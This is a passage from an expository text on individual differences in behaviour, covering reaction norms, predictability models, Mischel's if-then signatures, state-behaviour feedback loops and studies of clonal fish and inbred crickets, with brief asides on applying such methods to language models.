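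A negative correlation also means only that high-scoring fish had lower slopes, not that their lines were flatter. Activity fell slightly on average when the fish moved from clear to cloudy water, so for many of them a lower slope may have been a steeper decline. O'Dea, Noble and Nakagawa (2021), in *Unifying individual differences in personality, predictability, and plasticity*, recommend plotting every individual's line before interpreting such a correlation. To measure how much an animal changes in either direction, they suggest using the absolute value of the slope.

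Mitchell and Houslay are wary of absolute slopes. In many populations, some animals raise their score in a new context while others lower it. Researchers who rank these animals by the size of the change may describe one that didn't change as constrained, when its response was close to the average. Mitchell and Houslay would rather know how each animal behaves in each context, since that is what affects its survival. Their preference is a sensible default, but absolute slopes are still useful for some questions, such as which animals keep their physiology most stable in the heat.

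### Individual differences in predictability

Like the basic repeatability model, the reaction norm model treats all animals as equally predictable. Highcock and Carter (2014), in *Intraindividual Variability of Boldness Is Repeatable across Contexts in a Wild Lizard*, tested this assumption in the Namibian rock agama. One observer walked toward each male at 4 kilometers per hour and measured the distance between them when the lizard fled. A shorter distance indicates a bolder lizard. The main analysis used 383 distances from 34 males, about 11 each, over a dry season and the wet breeding season that followed.

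A model with a separate residual variance for each male fitted much better than one with a shared variance. The highest estimated variance was 39 times the lowest. If the males were equally variable, chance would typically produce only about a sevenfold gap with 11 tests each. The gap was larger within a single season, about 77-fold, but that figure rests on about six tests per male, and with so few tests chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 18-fold.

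Better evidence comes from comparing the seasons, because chance errors in the dry season shouldn't recur in the wet one. For the 31 males with enough tests in both, variability had a repeatability of 0.61 (95 percent interval 0.33 to 0.78). Males that were erratic in one season tended to be erratic in the other, so predictability met the definition of a personality trait. There was also weak evidence that the males became more variable in the wet season.

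Highcock and Carter warn that the lizards' territories may explain the repeatability. They observed each male in his own territory, and most territories changed little between seasons. A male with patchy cover might flee at very different distances each season, depending on where he was basking. To separate the effect of the lizard from that of his territory, researchers would have to measure the same males in several territories.

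The scale of measurement may also explain why bolder males were more variable. Highcock and Carter analyzed the logarithm of the distance, which makes the same variation in meters larger when the average is short. If one male flees at 2 meters on average and another at 4, and both typically vary by half a meter, the bolder male's variance is about four times as large on a log scale. Boldness lasts across seasons in this species, so this effect could also account for some of the repeatability of variability. Other species don't show a consistent pattern. According to Highcock and Carter, average activity and variability were unrelated in mosquitofish, while shyer hermit crabs, which took longer to emerge from their shells, were more variable.

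### Estimating all three together

O'Dea and colleagues set out a model that estimates behavioral type, plasticity and predictability together. It keeps the equation for the reaction norm and adds another for each individual's residual variance, V_i:

ln(V_i) = ν + d_i

ν is the population's average on the log scale, and d_i is individual i's distance from it. The logarithm keeps the variance positive. If the typical residual variance is 4 and d_i has a standard deviation of 0.5, an animal one standard deviation above the average has a residual variance of 6.6, and one the same distance below has 2.4. The full version also allows residual variance to depend on influences such as sex and age.

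Statisticians call this a double hierarchical model because each individual has its own terms in both the equation for expected behavior and the equation for its spread. The model treats a_i, b_i and d_i as draws from a joint distribution, so researchers can estimate whether bolder or more plastic animals are also less predictable. Treating the d_i this way also pulls extreme estimates toward the average when they come from few tests, which reduces chance gaps like those among the agamas.

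Baker, Class and colleagues (2024), in *Active crocodiles are less sociable*, fitted a model of this kind, without individual slopes, to ten years of tracking data from 118 wild estuarine crocodiles. Receivers in an Australian river recorded each animal's position, which the researchers used to calculate monthly scores for activity, sociability and loyalty to a home range. Each animal had an average of 25 scores for the first two behaviors and 13 for the third. Repeatability was 0.37 for activity and only 0.13 for sociability. The crocodiles also differed in predictability, with the typical size of an animal's departures from its own average varying by about 30 percent among individuals.

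More sociable crocodiles were more consistent in their sociability, with a correlation of −0.56 between an animal's average and its residual spread. The correlation was −0.66 for loyalty to a home range and about zero for activity. The home-range result may partly come from how the researchers measured loyalty, which was by the overlap between an animal's home ranges in consecutive months. Overlap can't exceed 100 percent, so an animal with a very high average has little room to vary. This ceiling can't easily explain the result for sociability, because the average crocodile associated with only 7 percent of the others in its surroundings.

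### When noise looks like plasticity

Slopes are harder to measure than averages. Suppose a researcher tests each fish in the crossing population once with the predator's smell and once without it, and takes half the difference between the two scores as the fish's slope. The residuals add 2 to the variance of these slopes, bringing it to 3, of which only 1 comes from real differences between fish. Even if every fish responded identically, the observed slopes would have a variance of 2, and many of the plotted lines would cross. Four tests in each context would reduce the residual contribution to 0.5, and eight would reduce it to 0.25.

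A mixed model can separate real differences in slope from this noise, but only if each animal is tested repeatedly in each context. With one test per context, an unusual response to the context looks the same as an unusual day. Estimating predictability takes even more tests, because a few scores give only a rough idea of how much an animal's scores vary.

Even with repeated tests, the model can attribute noise to differences in plasticity if behavior is noisier in some contexts than in others. Suppose all the birds in a population respond equally to temperature, but their behavior is more erratic in warm years. A model with a single residual variance can account for the extra scatter only through differences in slope, so it may estimate that the birds' lines fan out as the temperature rises. Ramakers, Visser and Gienapp (2019), in *Quantifying individual variation in reaction norms*, simulated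 500 animals with almost no differences in slope. When the residual variance depended strongly on the environment but the model assumed it was constant, tests for slope differences had a false positive rate of well over 20 percent instead of the intended 5 percent, even with five observations per animal.

The same error can occur with real data. Ramakers and colleagues analyzed when female great tits laid their eggs in two Dutch populations, with about 5,000 broods in each. When their model had one residual variance, females in both populations appeared to differ in how they responded to spring temperature. At Hoge Veluwe, this was mostly an artifact. The estimated variance in slopes fell from 0.168 to 0.034 when the researchers allowed residual variance to differ between nine groups of years, and a model without individual slopes was adequate. The evidence for individual differences in plasticity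 was solid on the island of Vlieland, where the estimate fell from 1.89 to 0.96 but stayed clearly above zero. The better-supported estimate was 1.89, which means that females' slopes typically differed from the average by about 1.4 days per degree.

Adding more residual variances isn't always safer. In a study of sand lizards, the estimated variance in slopes fell from 10.4 to zero when the researchers fitted a separate residual variance for every year. Ramakers and colleagues suspect this model had too many parameters for the data, and that the best answer lay somewhere in between. They recommend comparing several groupings of the contexts and using simulations to check whether a study could have detected realistic differences in slope. In their own simulations, adding observations per animal improved the estimates more than adding environments did.

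Errors can also enter after the model has been fitted, because researchers often correlate each animal's estimated slope or variability with another variable, such as body mass, as if the estimates were exact. Highcock and Carter did this with their agamas, so their reported standard error understates the uncertainty in the link between boldness and variability. O'Dea and colleagues recommend repeating the calculation across the full range of values plausible under the model for each animal, so that the final result includes this uncertainty.

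## The person–situation debate and if-then signatures

Psychologists began to find inconsistency in people's behavior in the 1920s, half a century before Huntingford tested her sticklebacks. Many expected broad traits such as honesty and sociability to show in almost any situation, but when they observed the same people in several situations, the correlations between people's behavior in one situation and another were much lower than they had expected.

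### Honest on one test, dishonest on the next

Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May directed the Character Education Inquiry, a five-year project at Teachers College, Columbia University. They gave schoolchildren chances to cheat, lie or steal and recorded what each child did. In one test, pupils marked their own answer sheets without knowing that the researchers had already copied them. In the 1928 results, children's honesty in one situation correlated at only about 0.2 with their honesty in another.

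The situation also affected how many children cheated. Time magazine reported that 3 percent of 245 Manhattan pupils cheated when teachers watched them closely during May's tests, and that more cheated when the teachers left the room or stopped paying attention. This difference is compatible with a trait of honesty, since the least honest children could still have cheated most in both conditions. The low correlations are evidence against such a trait, because they mean that the children's ranking changed from one situation to the next.

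Theodore Newcomb got a similar result in 1929. *Toward an Integrative Science of the Person* (Mischel, 2004) describes his study of introversion and extraversion in 51 boys at a summer camp. Newcomb collected daily records of the boys' behavior in 21 situations, including how much of the time each boy talked at table, and found an average correlation between situations of about 0.14.

### Mischel's argument

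Walter Mischel reviewed this research in his 1968 book *Personality and Assessment*. His argument about behavior can be laid out in three steps:

1. If broad traits directly determined behavior, people would keep roughly the same order in different situations. The most conscientious person in class would also be among the most conscientious at home.
2. In practice, the order changes a great deal. Correlations between single behaviors in different situations are usually between 0.1 and 0.3.
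3. Broad traits therefore don't directly determine behavior, and what someone does in one situation is a poor guide to what they will do in another.

The book also made a separate claim about how well people's questionnaire answers predict their behavior, rather than how well one behavior predicts another. Mischel coined the phrase "personality coefficient" for the correlation of 0.20 to 0.30 that researchers typically found between a questionnaire score and anything measured by other means. Funder (2009) quotes the passage in *Persons, behaviors and situations*. At a correlation of 0.30, a questionnaire score accounts for 9 percent of the variance in the behavior. This claim is more relevant than the first to anyone who gives questionnaires to language models.

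Mischel's argument leaves open the possibility that people differ consistently in some way that a correlation between two situations doesn't measure. Many psychologists mistakenly thought he was denying that personality exists.

### Averages, effect sizes and two kinds of consistency

Seymour Epstein replied in 1979 that a single act is a poor measure of a person, and that averages over many occasions are much more consistent. The Spearman–Brown formula predicts that if behavior in any two situations correlates at 0.14, as it did on average among Newcomb's boys, averages over 21 situations should correlate at 0.77 with averages over another 21 of the same kind. Diener and Larsen (1984) analyzed reports of feelings that 42 people made on 3,512 randomly chosen occasions. Single responses were rarely very consistent, but people's average levels tended to be stable over time and consistent across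 situations.

Averaging makes it easier to predict other averages, but it helps much less with single situations. On the same assumptions, a boy's average over 21 situations would correlate at only 0.33 with his behavior in one new situation. Epstein showed that people differ in their average behavior, which Mischel accepts, but a teacher still can't tell from those averages which pupil will cheat on Friday's test.

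David Funder and Daniel Ozer questioned whether a correlation of 0.3 is small. In 1983, they took some of social psychology's best-known demonstrations of the power of situations and calculated the correlation between the situation people were in and what they did. The results were similar to the correlations that Mischel had called low. Richard Nisbett had by then raised the upper limit for traits to 0.4. According to Funder, someone using correlations of this size to predict which of two outcomes will occur would be right 65 to 70 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

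This is a good answer to anyone who thinks traits are too weak to matter, but it doesn't show that people keep the same rank order across situations. A strong effect of situations also doesn't imply a weak effect of persons, as the example of the three steady fish shows. For this reason, Funder and Mischel both came to think it was a mistake to set persons against situations.

Mischel and Philip Peake distinguished consistency over time from consistency across situations. In a study published in 1982, they repeatedly sampled the conscientiousness of 63 Carleton College students in the classroom, the dormitory, the library and elsewhere, recording behaviors that other undergraduates had suggested. The students' behavior was stable over time within one type of situation but varied greatly between types. For example, a student might regularly come to class prepared but regularly return library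 books late.

The average repeatability of 0.37 in animals mostly reflects stability over time, so it should be compared with people's stability within one type of situation. Comparing it with Hartshorne and May's 0.2 would make animals look more consistent than people for no good reason.

Mischel and Shoda (1995), in *A Cognitive-Affective System Theory of Personality*, report that students who considered themselves consistently conscientious were no more consistent across situations than the others. But the pattern of situations in which they were more or less conscientious was more stable, with an average correlation near 0.5, compared with near zero for students who considered themselves inconsistent. The self-reports therefore reflected the stability of this pattern, although most psychologists would have taken them to mean consistency across situations.

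### What provoked the children at a summer camp

If behavior is stable within each type of situation and differs between types, the differences should form a stable pattern. Yuichi Shoda, Mischel and Jack Wright (1994) looked for such patterns at a residential summer camp that treated children with behavior problems, particularly aggression. Trained observers watched the children, who were 7 to 13 years old, for an average of 167 hours each over six weeks.

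Earlier researchers had mostly defined situations by place or activity, such as woodworking or the dining hall, but a child can be both teased and praised in the dining hall. Shoda and colleagues therefore asked children and staff to describe particular campers, and noted the conditions they mentioned, such as "when someone teases him about his glasses". Two features recurred: whether an encounter was friendly or hostile, and whether the other person was a child or an adult. The researchers used these features to choose five situations that observers could record wherever they happened. The five were a peer teasing, provoking or threatening the child; a peer approaching in a friendly way; an adult praising the child; an adult giving a warning; and an adult imposing a time-out from the group's activity.

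A person's if-then signature is their stable pattern of showing a behavior more in some situations and less in others. The invented figures below show how often two children respond to each situation with verbal aggression.

| | Camp average | Child A | Child B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peer teases | 40% | 50% | 40% |
| Adult warns | 20% | 50% | 15% |
| Adult gives time-out | 25% | 35% | 20% |
| Peer approaches in a friendly way | 5% | 0% | 45% |
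| Adult praises | 5% | 0% | 15% |
| Average of the five | 19% | 27% | 27% |

The two children are equally aggressive on average, and more aggressive than most of the camp. But A's if-then signature is to lash out when an adult gives a warning, while B's is to lash out when another child is friendly. A counselor who knew only the averages would give both children the same advice.

To test whether children's signatures last, Shoda and colleagues calculated how many standard deviations each child's behavior was from the camp average for each situation. This removed the effects that situations had on children generally. They then split each child's encounters into two samples and correlated the child's five scores in one sample with the five in the other. This correlation doesn't depend on the child's overall level, so an aggressive child doesn't get a high value just for being aggressive everywhere.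 If the variation between situations were only noise, the correlations would average zero.

| Average stability of the children's profiles | All five situations | The three hostile situations |
|---|---|---|
| Verbal aggression | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| Compliance | 0.41 | 0.45 |
| Whining | 0.28 | 0.08 |
| Prosocial talk | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| Physical aggression | not calculated | 0.32 |

All the five-situation averages were significantly above zero. The children showed almost no physical aggression when adults praised them, so the researchers couldn't calculate a profile for it. Across just the teasing, warnings and time-outs, the profiles for whining and prosocial talk were not reliably stable, but those for aggression and compliance were. Many children therefore responded in consistently different ways even to different kinds of hostile encounter.

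Two of the campers resembled the invented pair. Macmillan's *Situation-specific profiles of verbal aggression for two children*, a textbook figure drawn from the study, describes them as similar in overall verbal aggression. Child 9 was more than two standard deviations above the camp average when an adult gave a warning, but below average when a peer was friendly. Child 28 was most aggressive, relative to the other campers, when a peer was friendly. Profile stability was 0.89 for Child 9 and 0.49 for Child 28.

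Some of the stability may arise because warnings bring out the differences between aggressive and peaceful children more clearly than praise does. Every aggressive child would then stand out more after a warning, in both samples, and the profiles would be stable even if all the children shared one pattern and differed only in degree, like reaction norms that fan out. Child 28's profile doesn't fit that explanation, but we can't tell from the group averages how many of the other profiles do.

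Funder also objects that a signature is harder to measure than a person's average behavior, because it is what remains after that average is removed. In a 2008 study that estimated both, the stability of people's average behavior was about 0.80 and that of their signatures about 0.30, the same figure that had once seemed to discredit traits. He further warns that explanations based on narrow traits can become circular. Saying that someone dominates business meetings because they tend to dominate business meetings explains little. A broad trait such as extraversion also predicts other things, such as a taste for loud music, and those predictions may turn out to be wrong.

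The circularity objection applies only when researchers infer a signature from one kind of situation and test it on the same kind. A signature is informative if it predicts behavior in new places that share the relevant feature. For example, Child 9 should also react badly to warnings from teachers at school. The correlations between two samples from one camp don't test whether a signature predicts behavior outside the camp.

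### A trait as a distribution

William Fleeson kept the broad traits but changed what they describe. Several times a day for two to three weeks, he asked people how they had just been behaving, such as how talkative or organized they had been. The typical person went through nearly every level of nearly every trait, yet people's averages remained very stable. *Whole Trait Theory* (Fleeson and Jayawickreme, 2014) therefore defines an extravert as someone whose momentary states of extraversion have a high average, not someone who is always extraverted. The theory also describes the mechanisms that make people react differently to situations.

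Fleeson calls the full set of a person's states a density distribution. Its average corresponds to an animal's behavioral type, and its width combines plasticity and unpredictability, which the reaction norm model separates. Two people can have identical distributions but opposite signatures, as the children in the invented example would if their five percentages were rearranged.

*Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (Harry, Ngong and colleagues, 2026) is a recent attempt to measure the split. It scored 5,001 posts by 1,667 Reddit users, three per user, from different forums, on 26 psychological dimensions. About 26 percent of the variance was among users, somewhat less than the average for animals, and 74 percent was within them. But a language model inferred the scores from the text, and preparing the text in two different ways produced scores that correlated at only 0.06 on average for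 the same dimension. Much of the 74 percent may therefore be measurement error rather than change in the writers.

### How signatures differ from reaction norms

Signatures and reaction norms both describe an individual by what it does in each context, and in both frameworks a stable response to context is part of personality. Statistically, a signature is an individual-by-context interaction. The two differ mainly in how researchers define the contexts.

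A reaction norm usually describes how behavior changes along one measured gradient, such as water temperature. A researcher can put 18, 20 and 22 degrees in order without knowing what they mean to the fish, and can use the reaction norm to predict behavior at 21. Teasing, praise and time-outs have no such order, so an if-then signature is closer to the character state model. A researcher can't use the signature to predict behavior in a sixth situation without knowing which of the five that situation resembles.

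Mischel and Shoda think situations should be classed by their meaning to the person, because people have no reason to behave differently across distinctions that matter only to the researcher. This is a sensible requirement, but taken too far it would make the theory impossible to refute, because a psychologist could explain any inconsistent behavior by saying that the two situations must have meant different things to the person. The camp study avoided this by using the same situations for all the children. It chose them in advance from what people at the camp commonly noticed, so they reflected shared meanings rather than each child's own.

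Researchers have no agreed list of situations to sample from. Saucier, Bel-Bahar and Fernandez (2007) thought that the lack of a representative set had held back research on signatures. A study that sampled only hostile encounters would miss what was most distinctive about Child 28. The same problem arises in choosing prompts for language models. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) have already applied Mischel and Shoda's theory to these models in *A comparative study of large language models and human personality traits*.

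The human research is a good precedent for defining traits by observed behavior and for naming the situations in the definition. An observer can check whether a child is "verbally aggressive when an adult gives a warning" without asking the child anything. The research is a weaker precedent for assuming that every individual has a lasting signature. *Idiographic Traits* reports that people have their own personality structures, which are sensitive to situations, but that these structures were consistent over time in only some people.

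### What the observer still decides

Replacing questionnaires with observation moves some of the judgment from the subject to the observer. Observers at the camp had to decide whether a remark was teasing or a friendly joke, and whether the reply was aggressive. An observer who already thought of Child 9 as unable to take a warning might have heard more aggression in his replies, which would make his profile look more stable than it was. Mischel reports high agreement between the trained observers, but observers who share an expectation can agree and still be wrong. Having different people code the two samples, without knowing the child's history, would reduce the problem.

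Smartphones can record behavior without a human observer. *Behavioral Consistency in the Digital Age* used 28,692 days of smartphone records from 780 people. A statistical model was trained on six days of each person's data to identify whose phone a day's record came from. It was right 35.8 percent of the time using how often the person opened each app, and 38.5 percent using how long they spent on it. Guessing would be right about once in 780 tries. But the records show only which apps people opened and for how long, so a researcher would still have to decide whether opening a messaging app 50 times a day counts as being sociable.

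## Internal states and feedback as causes of lasting differences

A fish can dart for cover in less than a second. If behavior can change this quickly, every animal could do whatever works best in each situation, and differences between individuals should fade. The constraint hypothesis attributes their persistence to shared genes and limited plasticity. Another explanation is that the best behavior differs between animals because their states differ. A state is a feature of an individual, such as its energy reserves, size or experience, that affects which behavior works best for it.

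A starving fish may have to feed near a trout that a well-fed fish can avoid. Both fish could follow the same rule and still behave differently for as long as their reserves differ. How long this difference lasts therefore depends on how slowly the state changes. A stomach empties within hours, but body size changes over months, and some experiences affect an animal for the rest of its life.

Schausberger and Nguyen (2024) studied one such experience in *Early social isolation disrupts adult personality expression in group‐living mites*. They raised predatory mites either alone or in groups from hatching, then filmed the adult females in groups of six. Females raised alone moved faster and kept farther away from the others. Only one of their behaviors measured in groups was repeatable, the number of close neighbors, while speed, area explored and several others were repeatable in group-raised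 females. When the mites were observed alone, however, activity was repeatable only in those raised alone. For activity, at least, individual differences were therefore clearest in conditions like those in which the mites had grown up.

### From one state to three behavioral types

The earlier example of a fish with an unreliable cue shows how differences in size could produce differences in personality. Trout were present on 10 days in 100, and the cue was right 80 percent of the time. Let k be the harm from a day of feeding in the open when trout are present, as a multiple of the harm from a day of hiding unnecessarily. Over 100 days, the total harm is 10k for a fish that always feeds, 2k + 18 for one that follows the cue, and 90 for one that always hides.

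A fish does best by always feeding if k is below 2.25, by following the cue if k is between 2.25 and 36, and by always hiding if k is above 36. Large fish are harder for trout to swallow, so k falls as a fish grows. The largest fish should therefore be consistently bold and the smallest consistently shy, and only those in between should change their behavior with the cue. *Recent models for adaptive personality differences* describes a published model that makes the same prediction for animals that differ in body size.

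That model doesn't explain why the animals differ in size or why they stay different. State-based explanations often have this gap, because they attribute lasting differences in behavior to lasting differences in state, which also need explaining. Sih, Mathot and colleagues (2015), in *Animal personality and state–behaviour feedbacks*, propose that behavior can itself maintain the differences in state. For example, a bold fish eats more, and what it eats may affect how bold it is the next day.

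### Two feedback loops

The effect of this feedback depends on whether well-fed animals take more risks or fewer. If good condition helps a fish escape from predators, boldness is less dangerous for a well-fed fish. Being bold brings it more food, which improves its condition further. A thin fish has to stay near cover, so it finds less food and becomes thinner. Biologists call this positive feedback mechanism "state-dependent safety".

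Negative feedback reduces differences in animals' reserves. A well-fed fish has more to lose and less need of food, so it hides and uses up its reserves, while a thin fish risks feeding in the open because it might otherwise starve. Biologists call the well-fed fish's caution "asset protection" and the thin fish's risk-taking "starvation avoidance". Expected future offspring can also be an asset, since an animal that expects many has more to lose by dying.

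Suppose fish use 2.5 units of reserves a day and gain 0.5 units for each hour they feed in the open. A fish with 10 units feeds for 5 hours a day, so its reserves stay the same. Fish A starts with 11 units and fish B with 9. In the positive loop, a fish feeds one hour more for each unit it has above 10 and one hour less for each unit below. In the negative loop, it does the reverse.

| | Positive loop: reserves of A and B | Positive loop: hours in the open | Negative loop: reserves of A and B | Negative loop: hours in the open |
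|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 11.0 and 9.0 | 6.0 and 4.0 | 11.0 and 9.0 | 4.0 and 6.0 |
| Day 2 | 11.5 and 8.5 | 6.5 and 3.5 | 10.5 and 9.5 | 4.5 and 5.5 |
| Day 3 | 12.3 and 7.8 | 7.3 and 2.8 | 10.3 and 9.8 | 4.8 and 5.3 |
| Day 4 | 13.4 and 6.6 | 8.4 and 1.6 | 10.1 and 9.9 | 4.9 and 5.1 |

The gap in reserves grows by half each day in the positive loop and shrinks by half in the negative one. By day 4 it is 6.75 units in the first case and 0.25 in the second. The positive loop can't continue for long, because on day 5 fish B would stop feeding and then starve. A real fish can store only so much fat, and one close to starvation will probably take risks however weak it is. These limits act as negative feedback at the extremes, so positive feedback could leave a population with fat, bold fish and thin, shy ones that don't diverge further.

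Luttbeg and Sih (2010), in *Risk, resources and state-dependent adaptive behavioural syndromes*, modeled these mechanisms and found that asset protection and starvation avoidance could explain short-term differences in behavior. The review *Animal personality in multiple stressor environments* adds that they may not explain long-term differences, whereas state-dependent safety can. It also reports a model in which state-dependent safety produced the most personality variation at intermediate combinations of predation and food. A likely reason is that extreme conditions push all the animals the same way. If food is plentiful and predators are rare, every animal soon becomes well fed and bold. If food is scarce and predators are common, hardly any can build up the reserves that would make boldness safe.

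Temporary good condition can also lead to a longer-lasting advantage. The same review describes young meerkats that spent more time learning to forage when they were in good condition and became more efficient at it. A meerkat that was briefly in good condition when young may therefore still find food more easily long after it has lost the extra fat.

Foraging together can stop negative feedback from evening out two animals' energy reserves. *Recent models* describes a model of two animals that repeatedly choose between staying in a refuge and going out to feed, and do better when they feed together. The one with lower reserves leaves first and returns last. If it went alone, it would catch up with its partner, but the partner also benefits from going along, so both eat and the hungrier animal stays hungrier. It leads again the next time, although the review classes this as only a short-term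 difference. *The emergence of leaders and followers in foraging pairs* extends the analysis to pairs whose members differ in quality, a difference that may last longer than one in reserves.

Researchers could tell the loops apart by giving some animals extra food for a week and then returning them to the normal diet. With negative feedback, the fed animals should soon behave like the others again. With strong positive feedback, they should stay bolder, or become bolder still, after the extra food ends. A correlation between condition and boldness can't distinguish the loops on its own, because it doesn't show which caused the other.

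### How much of personality do internal states explain?

If differences in state maintain personality, individuals' average behavior should be correlated with their average state. *Meta-analysis reveals weak associations between intrinsic state and personality* (Niemelä and Dingemanse, 2018) combined estimates of this correlation from published studies. The states theorists had emphasized were metabolism, hormones, energy reserves and body size.

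The meta-analysis required correlations among individuals rather than raw correlations. Only 22 percent of the studies that claimed to estimate individual-level associations had done so.

More aggressive, bold, exploratory or active animals tended to have higher metabolic rates or hormone levels, or to be heavier or larger. The results for weight and size fit state-dependent safety better than asset protection, which predicts that animals with larger reserves will be more cautious. But state and behavior shared only about 5 percent of their among-individual variation. This would correspond to an r_among of 0.22, since the shared proportion is the square of the correlation.

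Niemelä and Dingemanse offered four possible interpretations. The simplest is that adaptive explanations based on internal states account for little of the variation in personality. Another, compatible with the first, is that causes other than internal states matter more.

They also suggested that researchers look for nonlinear effects and for several states acting together. If thin fish are bold because they are starving, fat fish are bold because they can escape, and the rest are cautious, the linear correlation between state and boldness may be zero even though state strongly affects boldness. Four unrelated states that each accounted for 5 percent of the variation would together account for 20 percent, which would still leave most of it unexplained.

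The last possibility is that the studies did not test the theory appropriately. For example, a researcher might measure metabolic rate in a species where the relevant state is skill at finding food. This concern is fair, but researchers could use it to dismiss any negative result, since there is always another state to measure. State-based explanations are easier to test when researchers name the state in advance and predict whether it will make animals bolder or shyer.

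Consistent differences in behavior are not always linked to differences in internal state, and the links that do appear can be misleading. *Behavioural Syndrome in a Solitary Predator Is Independent of Body Size* (Nyqvist, Gozlan and colleagues, 2012) reports that young pike differed consistently in how they foraged with and without a predator or competitor in view, but neither size nor growth rate explained the differences. In 75 female bush Karoo rats, an African rodent, resting metabolic rate was associated with exploration and distance travelled. But *Associations between metabolic rate and personality in a free-living small mammal* attributes the links between metabolism and personality to the rats' dates of birth. If rats born at different times of year differ in both metabolism and behavior, the two will be correlated even if neither affects the other.

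In these studies, genes explain more of the variation in personality than any internal state does. Careau and colleagues cite an estimate that inherited genetic differences account for 52 percent of the variation in animal personality. One way to study the rest is to raise genetically identical animals in the same conditions.

### Clones raised alike

The Amazon molly is a small, all-female fish that reproduces by cloning. A female needs sperm from a related species to start her eggs developing, but the offspring normally inherit only her genes. She gives birth to live young that need no parental care, so researchers can separate them on the day they are born.

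In *Behavioural individuality in clonal fish arises despite near-identical rearing conditions*, Bierbach, Laskowski and Wolf (2017) isolated some newborn mollies immediately and kept others in groups of four for 7 or 28 days before isolating them. The mothers were all sisters from one brood, and the researchers divided each brood they used among the three treatments. The isolated fish couldn't see or touch each other, but water carrying their scent flowed between their compartments. When the fish were seven weeks old, the researchers put each one in an open tank four times, two days apart, and measured how far it swam in five minutes.

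| | Isolated from birth | 7 days in a group | 28 days in a group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fish tested | 31 | 31 | 32 |
| Among-individual variance | 19.4 | 18.0 | 11.4 |
| Within-individual variance | 39.4 | 30.9 | 26.2 |
| Repeatability | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| 95 percent interval | 0.13 to 0.52 | 0.13 to 0.57 | 0.09 to 0.51 |

Repeatability in the isolated fish was 0.35, almost the same as the average of 0.37 for animals in general. It should have been close to zero if genes and obvious differences in upbringing were the only causes of personality. Time with other fish made no detectable difference. The among-individual variance was about 40 percent lower in the fish that had spent 28 days in a group, but the estimates were too uncertain to show that this difference was real. The difference barely shows in repeatability because the within-individual variance was lower too.

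The fish were seven weeks old when tested, so the experiment couldn't show when they had become different. To find out, in *The emergence and development of behavioral individuality in clonal fish*, Laskowski, Bierbach and colleagues (2022) moved newborn mollies into separate tanks and photographed them every three seconds, 11 hours a day, for 70 days. They obtained complete records for 26 fish from eight mothers. If individuality came from small differences in experience that feedback magnified, it should have been absent at first and then grown.

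The repeatability of hourly swimming speed was already high on the first day, at 0.65 (95 percent interval 0.48 to 0.80). This figure isn't directly comparable with the 0.35 from the earlier experiment, because it comes from 11 consecutive hours, and a fish still disturbed by the move to its tank might have been slow in all of them. But fish that swam faster in the first week also tended to swim faster in the tenth, so at least some of the early difference lasted.

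Over the ten weeks, the differences between the fish grew and their behavior became easier to predict. Behavior in the later weeks predicted behavior several weeks ahead better than behavior in the earliest weeks did. Laskowski and colleagues point out that biologists usually take growing differences like these as a sign of positive feedback.

Random change can also produce this pattern. Suppose the among-individual variance is 4 in week 1, and each week every fish's average shifts up or down by a random amount that adds 1 to the variance. By week 10 the variance will be 13. The correlation between individuals' averages will be √(4/9), or 0.67, between weeks 1 and 6, and √(8/13), or 0.78, between weeks 5 and 10. The differences grow and become more predictive without any feedback, because later shifts are small compared with the differences already accumulated.

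The data also give little support to a feedback loop involving food and growth. Each fish received a standard ration and had no competitors in its compartment. Some fish were consistently larger than others, but they didn't differ consistently in growth rate, and size and growth together explained almost none of the variation in swimming speed. If there was positive feedback, it probably involved some other state, such as hormones or the development of the nervous system.

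### What could make clones different at birth?

Clonal fish, unlike copies of one language model, are never exact duplicates. Laskowski and colleagues suggest several influences from before birth that may have made their fish differ. Mothers may have given their eggs different amounts of nutrients or hormones. The embryos may have differed in epigenetic marks, which are chemical changes that affect how active a gene is without altering its sequence. Chance events may also have made their brains and bodies develop slightly differently. After birth, the fish could have had different experiences in the few hours before the researchers moved them.

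Mothers may have a large influence. Gallagher, Perkes and colleagues (2026), in *Born This Way*, followed 107 mollies from 13 mothers for their first four weeks. They exposed about half of the young to water from a tank where a predatory fish ate a small molly twice a week. The exposed mollies swam more slowly and spent more time near a refuge than the others, but the among-individual variance was about the same in both groups.

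| Share of variance | Swimming speed | Refuge use |
|---|---|---|
| Between mothers | 66% | 2% |
| Between individuals, apart from their mothers | 6% | 27% |
| Remainder | 28% | 71% |

The mothers' swimming speed before they gave birth did not predict their offspring's, so Gallagher and colleagues suspect that nutrients, hormones or epigenetic marks are responsible instead. Siblings from one brood are also born on the same day and moved to their tanks on the same day, so conditions on those days may account for some of the 66 percent. The statistical model adjusted for the time of year, but only in four broad periods.

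Unlike Gallagher and colleagues, Laskowski and colleagues had found no evidence that mothers mattered, perhaps because they studied fewer fish and fewer mothers. In Gallagher and colleagues' study, the repeatability of swimming speed also started low and stayed below 0.2 until after the third week, but this figure excludes differences between mothers. The shares in the table give a repeatability over all four weeks of 6/(6 + 28), or about 0.18, when a fish is compared with its siblings, and (66 + 6)/100, or 0.72, when it is compared with all the fish. Much of the apparent disagreement between the two studies may therefore depend on whether a lasting difference between families counts as individuality.

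Gallagher and colleagues conclude that individuality is "seeded before birth". The differences between mothers support this for swimming speed. The evidence is weaker for refuge use, where mothers had little influence and repeatability rose from a low level to above 0.5. Predator cues didn't change the amount of individuality, which rules out this kind of stress as an important cause but not other experiences after birth.

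### A test of the standard model

Clonal fish are a problem for what Sweep, Royauté and Dochtermann (2026), in *Genetic and environmental sources of behavioural individuality*, call the standard model. It divides the among-individual variance into two parts:

V_among = V_G + V_PE

V_G is the variance due to genetic differences. V_PE is the variance due to "permanent environmental effects", meaning influences, such as upbringing, whose effects last at least as long as the study. Among clones raised in the same conditions, both terms should be close to zero, so repeatability should be too.

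Sweep and colleagues tested the model with banded crickets. They compared five inbred lines with an outbred line that had kept much more of its genetic variation. The inbred lines began with 23 generations of mating between siblings, so the crickets within each line were almost genetically identical. All the lines lived in the same room on the same diet. They put each cricket in an open arena up to three times and measured how far it walked in 220 seconds, which gave 611 usable trials from 238 crickets.

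| | Outbred | Inbred |
|---|---|---|
| Among-individual variance | 2.3 | 0.81 |
| Within-individual variance | 3.4 | 4.6 |
| Repeatability | 0.41 | 0.15 |

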